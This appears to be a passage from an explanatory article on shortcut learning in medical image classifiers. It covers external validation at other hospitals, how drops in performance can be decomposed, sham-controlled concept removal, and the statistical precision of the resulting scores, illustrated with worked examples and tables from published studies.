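DeGrave and colleagues describe several shortcuts that might survive testing on external data. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex could score above chance at both without detecting any disease. The team found that networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Patients' position in the image also differed similarly between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, and moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image raised its COVID-19 score.

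The team concluded from this, and from the networks losing half their performance at new hospitals, that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining external score depended on position or sex.

The drain is an even clearer case, because its use is standard practice. Zech and colleagues warn that classifiers exploiting common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical value. A drain detector could pass tests at any number of hospitals if they all supplied X-rays of patients who had already been treated.

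For this reason, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends that developers test the model at another hospital and also alter the suspected cue while preserving the clinical content. They should compare the model's predictions across groups defined by disease and cue, as well as across sites.

### How often scores fall

The best overall figures come from a review of 86 algorithms, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022). Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No study characteristic was associated with the size of the change, so we can't tell from the review how many of the falls were due to shortcuts. Yu and colleagues caution that a rise in performance may come from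 training data leaking into the external set, or from an unrepresentative set.

Many developers still do not test their models on external datasets. Two meta-analyses from 2026 found external validation in 7 of 15 studies (*Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*) and in 8 of 13 (*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*). An October 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, included only studies with both internal and external validation and found just six eligible ones from 2022 to 2025. All six used existing records, and the review concluded that generalisation was poor overall.

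Results for some tasks look better. For age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) reports a pooled sensitivity of 0.91 in studies with external validation and 0.90 in those without. The two groups of studies tested different algorithms, so the comparison cannot show how much any one algorithm's sensitivity changed at a new hospital.

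Even developers who test externally may not look for shortcuts. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026), researchers tested a classifier for COVID-19 and viral pneumonia at one outside hospital. They acknowledge running no targeted checks, such as hiding everything except the lungs.

### Other reasons for a fall

A classifier that uses only the lung can also do worse at a new hospital. Suppose patients at the second hospital have smaller collapses, so L matches the diagnosis in only 70% of them, while D still matches it in 90%. The L-only model's accuracy then falls to 70%, while the D-only model's stays at 90%. Someone who took the fall as proof of a shortcut would wrongly reject the L-only model, which is the better one, and keep the drain detector.

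Severity is one of several differences that can lower a score:

- **Prevalence.** A rarer disease lowers the share of positive calls that are correct. Zech's Mount Sinai network, set to catch 95% of cases, had a positive predictive value of 0.482 at Mount Sinai and 0.014 at the NIH. With unchanged specificity, it would still have been only about 0.02 at the NIH, because so few patients there had pneumonia. The AUC does not depend on prevalence in this way, provided that the patients with and without the disease look the same as before.
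- **Labelling.** The Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was more liberal than the practice at the other two sources. A classifier can lose points simply because the second hospital means something different by "pneumonia". It can also gain points if its own labels were noisy and the external ones are clean.
- **Scanners.** A blurrier machine can hide the lung's edge from a classifier that was looking for it.
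- **Patients.** Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from a portable machine, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients.

A new dataset can differ from the original in several ways at once. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) retested a classifier on a larger and more recent set of X-rays, and the classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The study examined time period, vaccination, age, sex and disease severity as possible causes.

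Overall accuracy doesn't show why a model scores as it does at a second hospital. An accuracy of 70% could come from the model that uses both signs, if drains there are uninformative, or equally from the L-only model, if collapses there are harder to see.

### Separating a change in cases from a change in the relation

Performance may fall partly because the external hospital has more patients who are hard to classify. The rest of the fall may come from a change in the relation between image and label, so that the same kind of image has a different chance of being positive. *CheXstray* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts death from COVID-19 patients' X-rays, which can become wrong as treatments improve even if the X-rays look the same.

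*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a simple check for models that output probabilities, which is to calculate the AUC a model should reach among the new patients if all its probabilities are correct. Suppose half the patients at the first hospital have a 10% risk of disease and half have a 90% risk. A perfectly calibrated model has an AUC of 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, where 0.18 is the share of pairs with tied scores. If the risks at the second hospital are 40% and 60%, its AUC is only 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60, although every probability is still right. An observed AUC of 0.60 would be no evidence against the model, but 0.50 would suggest that the relation between the predictors and the disease had changed.

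Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use labelled cases from both hospitals to divide a rise in error into parts. Let a and b be the shares of one type of case at hospitals A and B. The method constructs a shared mix in which that type's share is proportional to ab/(a + b), which favours types that are common at both. It then moves from A to B in three steps:

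1. Replace A's mix with the shared mix and keep A's error rates.
2. Keep the shared mix and replace A's error rates with B's.
3. Replace the shared mix with B's mix and keep B's error rates.

The first and third steps measure the effect of the mix, and the second measures the effect of a changed relation. Here is an invented example with two types of case:

| | Clear cases | Subtle cases |
|---|---|---|
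| Share at A | 80% | 20% |
| Share at B | 40% | 60% |
| Share in the shared mix | 64% | 36% |
| Error rate at A | 5% | 30% |
| Error rate at B | 8% | 38% |

The overall error rises from 10% at A to 14% after the first step, 18.8% after the second and 26% after the third. The mix therefore accounts for 4 + 7.2 = 11.2 points of the 16-point increase, and the changed relation for 4.8. Developers may be able to address a change in the mix by giving more weight to the subtle cases they already have, but a changed relation may require new labels from B or extra information about each patient.

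The division depends on how the analyst groups the cases, so the effect of a shortcut can count as either a changed mix or a changed relation. The D-only model's error rises from 10% to 50% when the drain stops predicting the disease. If the analyst groups patients by diagnosis alone, the mix is the same at both hospitals, because half the patients at each are ill, and the whole rise counts as a changed relation.

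If the analyst groups the cases by diagnosis and drain, the model's error rate in each group is the same at both hospitals. It is zero where drain and diagnosis agree and 100% where they disagree. The whole rise in the overall error rate is therefore attributed to a change in the mix of cases, so attributing a fall in performance to that mix does not rule out a shortcut. In this example, the shortcut is visible in the error rates within the groups, which the developers could have calculated at the first hospital.

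*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) describes another way to divide a fall in performance, among changes in particular variables. In one test with a classifier that predicts gender from photographs, the method attributed part of the fall to a change in how many people wore lipstick. To check whether this was reasonable, the researchers estimated the classifier's reliance on lipstick from how easily they could detect lipstick in its internal representation and how strongly lipstick correlated with the label, though neither of these measures reliance.

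These divisions need labels from the new hospital, and those labels may not exist yet. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, work from unlabelled images. They compare the classifier's outputs at the two hospitals, and use a second network, trained without labels, to compare the images. If either comparison shows a difference, they estimate the new hospital's disease prevalence from the classifier's outputs and resample the old hospital's images to match it. If the images no longer differ, they attribute the change to prevalence. If a difference remains, they conclude that the scanners or the patients changed, and compare outputs again to check whether prevalence changed too.

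Comparing outputs and comparing images are both necessary. With 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected only 25% of changes in scanner, while nearly all the image comparisons detected at least 80%. But the method assumes that the relation between image and label has stayed the same, so it cannot test that assumption.

The effect of a scanner is easiest to isolate when researchers digitise the same specimens on several machines. The disease is then identical in every copy, so differences in a model's predictions across scanners cannot come from the patients. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a project that used such copies to train a model to represent them alike. The variability of its predictions across scanners fell from 0.389 to 0.121, and its AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.768.

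### Estimating the external score without external data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to predict the external score from the training hospital's data alone. They assume that reliable signs of disease depend on structure, such as the shape of a lung, while many shortcuts depend on overall brightness or contrast. Randomly shuffling an image's pixels destroys the structure but leaves the overall brightness and contrast unchanged.

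The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the intact images and measure its AUC on an internal test set.
2. Reset the weights and train the same kind of model on images with randomly rearranged pixels, using a new arrangement at every pass through the data.
3. Measure the second model's AUC on test images rearranged in the same way.
4. Subtract the part of the second AUC that exceeds chance from the first AUC.

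estimated external AUC = internal AUC − (shuffled AUC − 0.5)

The team tested the method on 13 datasets, which also included heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and written discharge summaries. The table shows a selection. Some estimates differ from the formula's result by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Training data | External data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
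| MIMIC chest X-rays | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC chest X-rays | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | MIMIC | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| ECGs | Another hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries | Toronto hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

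On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. But for the classifiers trained on CheXpert, the internal AUC was closer to the observed score than the estimate was, and for the ECGs the estimate was 0.18 too low.

The team also tested the shuffled models on shuffled external data, where their average AUC was 0.52. What the models had learned was therefore almost useless on other datasets, which supports treating it as a shortcut. For ECGs the AUC was 0.60, so some of the subtracted information did carry over. Such information may even be medically relevant. For example, obesity raises the risk of an enlarged heart and may also change an X-ray's overall brightness.

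The opposite error occurs when a shortcut depends on shape or position. A hospital's corner marker may change the brightness counts very little, so a shuffled model could miss it, making the estimate too high. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest replacing the shuffling with a change suited to the task, such as hiding the lungs in a pneumonia dataset. A badly trained shuffled model would also make the dataset seem to have fewer shortcuts than it does.

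A more basic limitation is that the shuffled AUC comes from a second model, so it measures how well a model can predict from brightness, not how much the first model relies on it. If shuffling destroys the lung sign L but preserves the drain D as a number of bright pixels, the shuffled model could have an AUC of 0.90, the same as models that use only D or only L on intact images. The estimate for both the D-only and L-only models would then be 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.50 = 0.50. At a hospital where drains are uninformative, this is right for the D-only model, but the L-only model would still score 0.90.

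The formula also uses no information about the hospital where the model will be applied. It gives the same estimate whether or not drains predict the disease there, although the D-only model would score 0.90 if they do and 0.50 if they do not.

Adding a second source of training data does not reliably solve the problem either. Ong Ly's classifier trained on both MIMIC and NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.69 on CheXpert, compared with 0.73 when trained on MIMIC alone. The team suggests that a network may learn to recognise each source and apply that source's shortcuts.

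### Whether the test should match the place of use

One could object that a test at a distant hospital is irrelevant, since no classifier works everywhere. A hospital that plans to use a classifier on its own patients needs to know how well it performs on them. Failure on another country's scanners does not change that performance, and rejecting the classifier because of it could deprive patients of a useful tool. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* likewise calls for external test sets that represent the target population.

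The objection is right about which score should decide whether a hospital uses a classifier. But a test set that matches the training hospital in every respect is effectively an internal test. *Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator for the Automatic Detection of Individuals at Risk*, a study of a psychosis risk calculator, notes that the new patients must differ from the original ones for external validation to test whether a model transfers.

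X-rays can also differ between departments of one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the inpatient wards were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. A network identified the department correctly for every test image. Buying a new machine or moving an old one could break the association between an image's appearance and the pneumonia rate, and a classifier that relied on it would get worse even if the patients stayed the same.

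Developers therefore have reason to collect two external samples, one from the intended place of use, to estimate the score there, and one in which the suspected shortcut is related differently to the disease. For a classifier meant to find untreated collapsed lungs, X-rays taken on arrival in an emergency department can serve as both, because those patients do not have chest drains yet.

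## How to test a concept removal on external data

After removing the chest drain concept from a classifier and retraining it, developers can test it on images from another hospital. A good score there is stronger evidence of generalisation than a good internal score, but it does not by itself show that removing the concept helped, because the retraining may have improved the classifier in some other way or the second hospital's images may be easier to classify. Several teams have tested a removal or a related correction on data that differ from the training set, and their designs support different claims.

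### Removing race from X-ray and mammogram classifiers

Networks trained for diagnosis can also learn to recognise a patient's race. In *Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024), Correa, Pahwa and colleagues tried to remove this information. They used concept directions to find the layers that encode race, then retrained the network only up to those layers to limit the loss of accuracy.

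Correa, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning*, describe how an earlier version of the training worked. The network has one output for the diagnosis and another for race, and each training step has two passes. The first pass lowers the errors of both outputs:

loss = diagnosis loss + λ × race loss

The second pass changes the weights in the direction that raises the race loss, so the internal features lose information about race. The team set λ to 0.53.

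In the 2024 study, ordinary networks had an average AUC of 0.57 on external chest X-rays, compared with 0.87 for debiased networks trained only on internal data. Networks fine-tuned with data from the external setting reached 0.81. For mammograms, the team debiased a network using data from white, Black and Asian patients and tested it on mainly Hispanic patients. The average AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

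These results support the claim that the new training procedure transfers better to those datasets than ordinary training does, but they don't show that the ordinary networks relied on race. Fine-tuning closed 0.24 of the 0.30 gap on chest X-rays without targeting race, so much of the gap may come from differences in scanners or labels. Adversarial training can also change features unrelated to race. Training against an irrelevant attribute in the same way would show how much of the gain came from those changes.

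A higher average AUC doesn't mean that a network treats racial groups more equally. The 2021 study measured this on internal data by dividing each group's sensitivity by that of white patients. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counted as fair. Debiasing some of the layers improved the ratio for one lung condition from 1.33 to 1.11. For Asian patients with low-density breasts, it fell from 3.37 to 1.67, still well outside the fair range. No AUC changed by more than 0.03, so these changes would have been hard to detect from AUC alone.

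### Guiding a network towards signs of eye disease

A developer can also encourage a network to use a relevant concept instead of removing an irrelevant one. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The team pasted microaneurysms into photographs of healthy eyes, pasted healthy tissue into others for comparison, and used 128 such pairs to find the concept's direction inside the network. They then added a penalty to the training loss. In one version it was

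penalty = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

where z is the list of activations in a layer and ẑ is the part of z that lies along the concept's direction. The penalty is zero when z points entirely along that direction.

The networks were trained on one public collection, APTOS, and tested on five others. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test data | Ordinary network | With the penalty | Change |
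|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (internal) | 96.8 | 94.7 | −2.1 |
| RLDR | 52.1 | 51.8 | −0.3 |
| IDRiD | 68.7 | 69.5 | +0.8 |
| DeepDR | 55.8 | 58.3 | +2.5 |
| DDR | 57.2 | 59.7 | +2.5 |
| EyePACS | 52.1 | 52.3 | +0.2 |
| External average | 57.2 | 58.3 | +1.1 |

The external result supports the modest claim that guiding the network towards microaneurysms slightly improved its average transfer. It is not evidence about any particular shortcut, because the team did not remove one and did not know which cues differed between the collections. Both networks also performed close to chance on most of the external data, so the correction did not remove whatever caused the drop from 97%.

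In a separate experiment, the team added visual markers to the training images that matched the diagnosis. They first chose the strength of the penalty and other settings using validation images with the same markers. With these settings, the network barely improved on images with the markers reversed, because the best-scoring settings let it use the markers. Settings taken from an artificial dataset of coloured shapes worked much better.

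### Planted shortcuts and reversed correlations

Adding a shortcut to the training images deliberately makes an external result easier to interpret, because the developers know what they added. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) set aside 20% of the images to train a "teacher" network, then drew a small square on every remaining training X-ray of one class and none of the other. They trained a "student" network on this marked set while also making it match the teacher's predictions at several layers and at the output.

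The task was to distinguish X-rays showing pneumothorax from those with no finding. The team trained on CheXpert and tested on three sets of X-rays: CheXpert images in which squares were equally common in both classes, CheXpert images without squares, and 1,000 images without squares from MIMIC, another institution's collection. The table gives the AUCs.

| Square in training | Network | Squares balanced | No squares | MIMIC |
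|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Fixed position | Ordinary | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.548 |
| Fixed position | Student | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| Random position | Ordinary | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Random position | Student | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.763 |

The network trained without squares shows how well a network can do on the task, and the ordinary network's drop below that level measures the harm from training with squares. The student's results therefore support the claim that this procedure largely prevents the harm from a planted square, and that what the student learns instead transfers to MIMIC. The results do not show that the procedure avoids natural shortcuts such as chest drains, because these may predict pneumothorax in both collections.

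The rows for the randomly placed square also show how an external test can miss a shortcut. The ordinary network's AUC was only 0.05 below that of the network trained without squares on MIMIC, but about 0.20 below it on the balanced images. MIMIC contains no squares, so the shortcut could not mislead the network there. A developer who tested only on MIMIC would have greatly underestimated how much the shortcut could reduce the network's performance.

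Boland and colleagues also ran a control close to a sham, replacing the specialist teacher with one trained only on everyday photographs. With the fixed square, the AUC on the balanced images was 0.533 for ordinary training, 0.660 with the photograph-trained teacher and 0.747 with the specialist teacher. So about 60% of the improvement required no knowledge of pneumothorax.

The 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens changes only the correlation between patients' sex and their diagnosis. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, selected so that the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in 95% of cases. They then tested the networks on CheXpert's standard test images, on a subset in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and on one in which the correlation was reversed.

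| Training method | Standard | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial, against sex | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Rebalanced data | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Separate internal features for sex and disease (MINE) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

MINE splits the network's internal representation in two and penalises any information that the halves share. The results support the claim that rebalancing and MINE protect a network when the relation between sex and diagnosis changes. They don't show that the network would work at another hospital, because every image comes from the same collection.

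The scores are also a poor guide to what the model's features encode. Rebalancing and MINE had almost the same AUCs, but a simple classifier correctly predicted a patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time after rebalancing and 52%, close to chance, after MINE.

An internal test would have ranked these methods very differently. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of the benchmark, also tested networks on held-out images with the same 95% correlation as the training data. On these images, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.985 and MINE had 0.938. On images with the correlation reversed, the ordinary network's AUC fell to 0.458, while MINE's fell only to 0.877.

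### Settling the choices in advance

Developers should decide on everything that could affect the result before they open the external data. This includes the concepts to remove, the removal method, the training settings, the decision threshold and the subgroups to report.

This matches current guidance in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a 27-item checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. The statement defines evaluation data as distinct from the data used to train a model, tune its settings or choose between versions, with no patients in common.

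Developers still need data to choose the training settings, and Corbetta's experiment shows that ordinary internal validation data can favour models that use the shortcut. One solution is to build a validation set from internal patients in which the drain and the disease are unrelated, for example by taking 100 patients from each of the four combinations of drain and diagnosis. A model that relied on drains would do badly on this set, so developers could choose the settings without looking at the external data.

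### Comparing four models

The effect of removing a particular concept is the difference between a model that went through the removal and one that went through the same steps except the removal. Measuring this effect requires four models.

| Model | How developers make it | What a difference from the row above can show |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Leave it as it is | – |
| Retrained only | Repeat the training without removing anything | The effect of further training and a new random start |
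| Sham removal | Remove an unrelated concept of similar size, then retrain | The effect of deleting something in this way |
| Real removal | Remove the drain, then retrain | The effect of deleting the drain in particular |

The developers should give all three retrained models the same amount of training and the same settings, and train each from several random seeds to allow for chance differences between runs. The original model needs no extra seeds if it is the specific classifier a hospital uses.

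A sham removal should be about as large a change as the real one. If the real removal paints over drains, the sham should paint over an equally large area of the same X-rays while leaving the drains visible. Traces of the painting are then equally common in both sets of images, but only one set has lost its drains. If the real removal projects out a direction in the network, the sham direction should account for about as much variation in the activations. A random direction usually accounts for far less, so it would make the sham too weak. Several shams are safer than one, in case an apparently unrelated concept turns out to matter.

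The developers then score every model on internal patients, on external patients, and within each of the four combinations of drain and diagnosis. They also test the original model with its weights fixed, changing only the drain in the images. This test can use internal images, so it doesn't depend on the second hospital.

A study that removes a concept, retrains and tests on external data both develops models and evaluates them. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging prediction studies, with 16 questions about development and a separate 18 about evaluation. Someone assessing a concept removal would need both sets.

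### Calculating the contrast

A single number can express how much more the real removal helps at the external hospital than at the original one:

contrast = (external score of removal − external score of sham) − (internal score of removal − internal score of sham)

Suppose the sham model still relies on the drain and scores 90% at the internal hospital and 50% at the external one, while the removal model has learned the lung sign and scores 90% at both. The contrast is the difference between the two models' drops in score, (90 − 50) − (90 − 90) = 40 percentage points.

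Subtracting the internal difference between the removal and sham models from the external difference keeps a general improvement from being mistaken for better transfer. If the removal model scored two points higher than the sham at both hospitals, the contrast would be zero.

The contrast can also be positive when external performance hasn't improved. If the removal model scored 60% internally and 50% externally, the contrast would be (50 − 50) − (60 − 90) = 30 points, even though removal only lowered the internal score. The eye-disease study shows a milder version of this. With the ordinary network in place of a sham, its contrast is 1.1 − (−2.1) = 3.2 points, and about two-thirds of that comes from the internal loss. Developers should therefore report all four scores alongside the contrast.

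If the removal model and the sham model have equal internal scores but the removal model scores 40 points higher externally, this supports the claim that removing the drain, under this training procedure, improves transfer to the second hospital. It does not establish that the original model relied on the drain. Suppose the original used only the drain's clip, and neither the drain nor the clip is related to the disease at the second hospital. The original would score 90% internally and 50% externally, and a sham model that learned the drain would get the same scores. If the mask used to remove the drain also hides the clip, the removal model has to learn the lung sign, which produces the 40-point difference.

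The contrast is again 40 points. The original model's output would not change if the developers erased only the drain and left the clip visible, even though its poor external score seems to confirm that it used the drain. Only the fixed-weight test in this design would reveal that the output stays the same.

### How precise the scores are

Whether a contrast is convincing depends on the number of patients. Because the sham and removal models classify the same patients, the developers can compare them one patient at a time. Let d be 1 if only the removal model is right, −1 if only the sham model is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the contrast is

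√(variance of d externally / external patients + variance of d internally / internal patients)

Suppose that, of 100 external patients, the removal model alone is right for 45 and the sham alone for 5. The mean of d is then 0.40 and its variance is 0.50 − 0.40² = 0.34. Suppose also that, of 400 internal patients, each model alone is right for 9%, so the mean of d is 0 and its variance is 0.18. The external mean is 40 points higher than the internal mean, with a standard error of √(0.34/100 + 0.18/400) = 0.062, so the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 28 to 52 points. This interval includes the uncertainty from sampling patients but not the variation between training runs, which the developers must estimate from the different seeds.

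The subgroups are usually much less precise. Suppose a model is right for 14 of 25 patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain, an accuracy of 56%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to Wilson, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of patients and z = 1.96. With p = 0.56 and n = 25, the interval runs from about 37% to 73%. The model could be considerably worse than guessing or right nearly three times out of four. The CheXpert experiment that used a language model to pick out spurious features had test groups of exactly this size.

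Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 380 patients. If 2% of the external hospital's X-rays show a collapsed lung without a drain, the developers would have to collect about 19,000 X-rays to find that many. They could instead select equal numbers from each subgroup, but would then need to weight the results by the hospital's real mix of patients to estimate overall accuracy.

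Worst-group accuracy also tends to be underestimated, because it is the lowest of several uncertain scores. If a model is 70% accurate in all four groups and each has 25 patients, its lowest observed score will be about 61% on average. Comparing the removal model with the sham on the same groups reduces this bias, though it can still affect the less consistent model more.

A model's performance on new patients can be uncertain even when repeated training runs give similar results. Boland and colleagues also tested their method on skin lesions, using an external set of only 69 images per class. The network trained without planted shortcuts had an AUC of 0.677 on this set, with a standard deviation of 0.024 over five runs. All five runs used the same test images, so the standard deviation does not include the uncertainty from which images were chosen. With so few images, the 95% confidence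 interval for an AUC near 0.68 extends about 0.09 either side.

Moons and colleagues use "imprecision" to mean wide intervals that result from a small evaluation sample. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, also lists sample size under the tool's section on analysis, together with missing data, overfitting and the leaking of development data into the evaluation.

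### Why one hospital is not enough

One external hospital provides only one combination of scanners, patients, labelling habits and rules for inserting drains, even if it contributes 100,000 patients. More patients make the estimate of the model's score at that hospital more precise, but they cannot show how much the score would vary between hospitals. "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" makes the general point that testing a model in one setting does not validate it for others.

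Across the five eye-disease collections, the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.3 to +2.5 points, with an average gain of 1.1. If the collections are treated as a random sample of the places where the network might be used, the 95% interval for that average is about −0.5 to 2.8. Corbetta and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.0058), which matches the result of treating ten differences, from five collections and two kinds of starting network, as independent. But two results from the same collection share its scanners and labels, so the evidence that the gain would extend to a sixth collection is weaker than p = 0.0058 would imply.

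Testing at several hospitals can also show whether the drain explains the improvement. Suppose the sham model uses only the drain, which matches the diagnosis in a share q of a hospital's patients, and the removal model scores 90% everywhere. The contrast, which is the removal model's accuracy minus the sham model's, is then 90% − q. It should be zero where drains match the diagnosis in 90% of patients, as in training, 40 points where they match in 50%, and 80 points where they match in 10%. If the contrast is about 40 points at all three hospitals, the removal probably deleted some other cue along with the drain. The developers can count drains at each hospital and write down the expected pattern before they score any model.

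Some teams already use more than one external source. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* reports tests of debiased COVID-19 classifiers on emergency admissions to four separate groups of UK hospitals. *Generative Counterfactual Augmentation for Bias Mitigation* describes a correction for pneumonia classifiers and reports tests of it on both CheXpert and MIMIC.

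### When external data become tuning data

An external dataset stops being external once developers use its results to change the model. They might notice a poor score, add the clip to the list of concepts to remove, retrain and test again. Each step is reasonable, but after several rounds they have chosen the list partly because it suits the patients in that dataset.

Picking the version that scores best on the external data can greatly exaggerate its accuracy, even if none of the changes helps. Suppose the developers try 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 70%, on the same 100 external patients. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will score about 79% on average, but it would still average 70% on new patients. Real versions tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration but does not eliminate it.

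An external dataset can also influence a model's development through published results. CheXpert and MIMIC appear in many studies, and a developer who adopts a method because it did well on MIMIC has already used MIMIC to choose it. A network pretrained on public medical images may even have been trained on the test X-rays. Moons and colleagues define data leakage as any inadvertent use of development data in the evaluation, which is broad enough to cover both cases.

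Developers who want to learn from a failure at an external hospital can leave data from a second external hospital untouched. They can then study the errors at the first, revise the concept list and retrain as often as they like, provided they report this as development. When they have finished, they should test the final versions of all four models once on the untouched data and publish the result, favourable or not.
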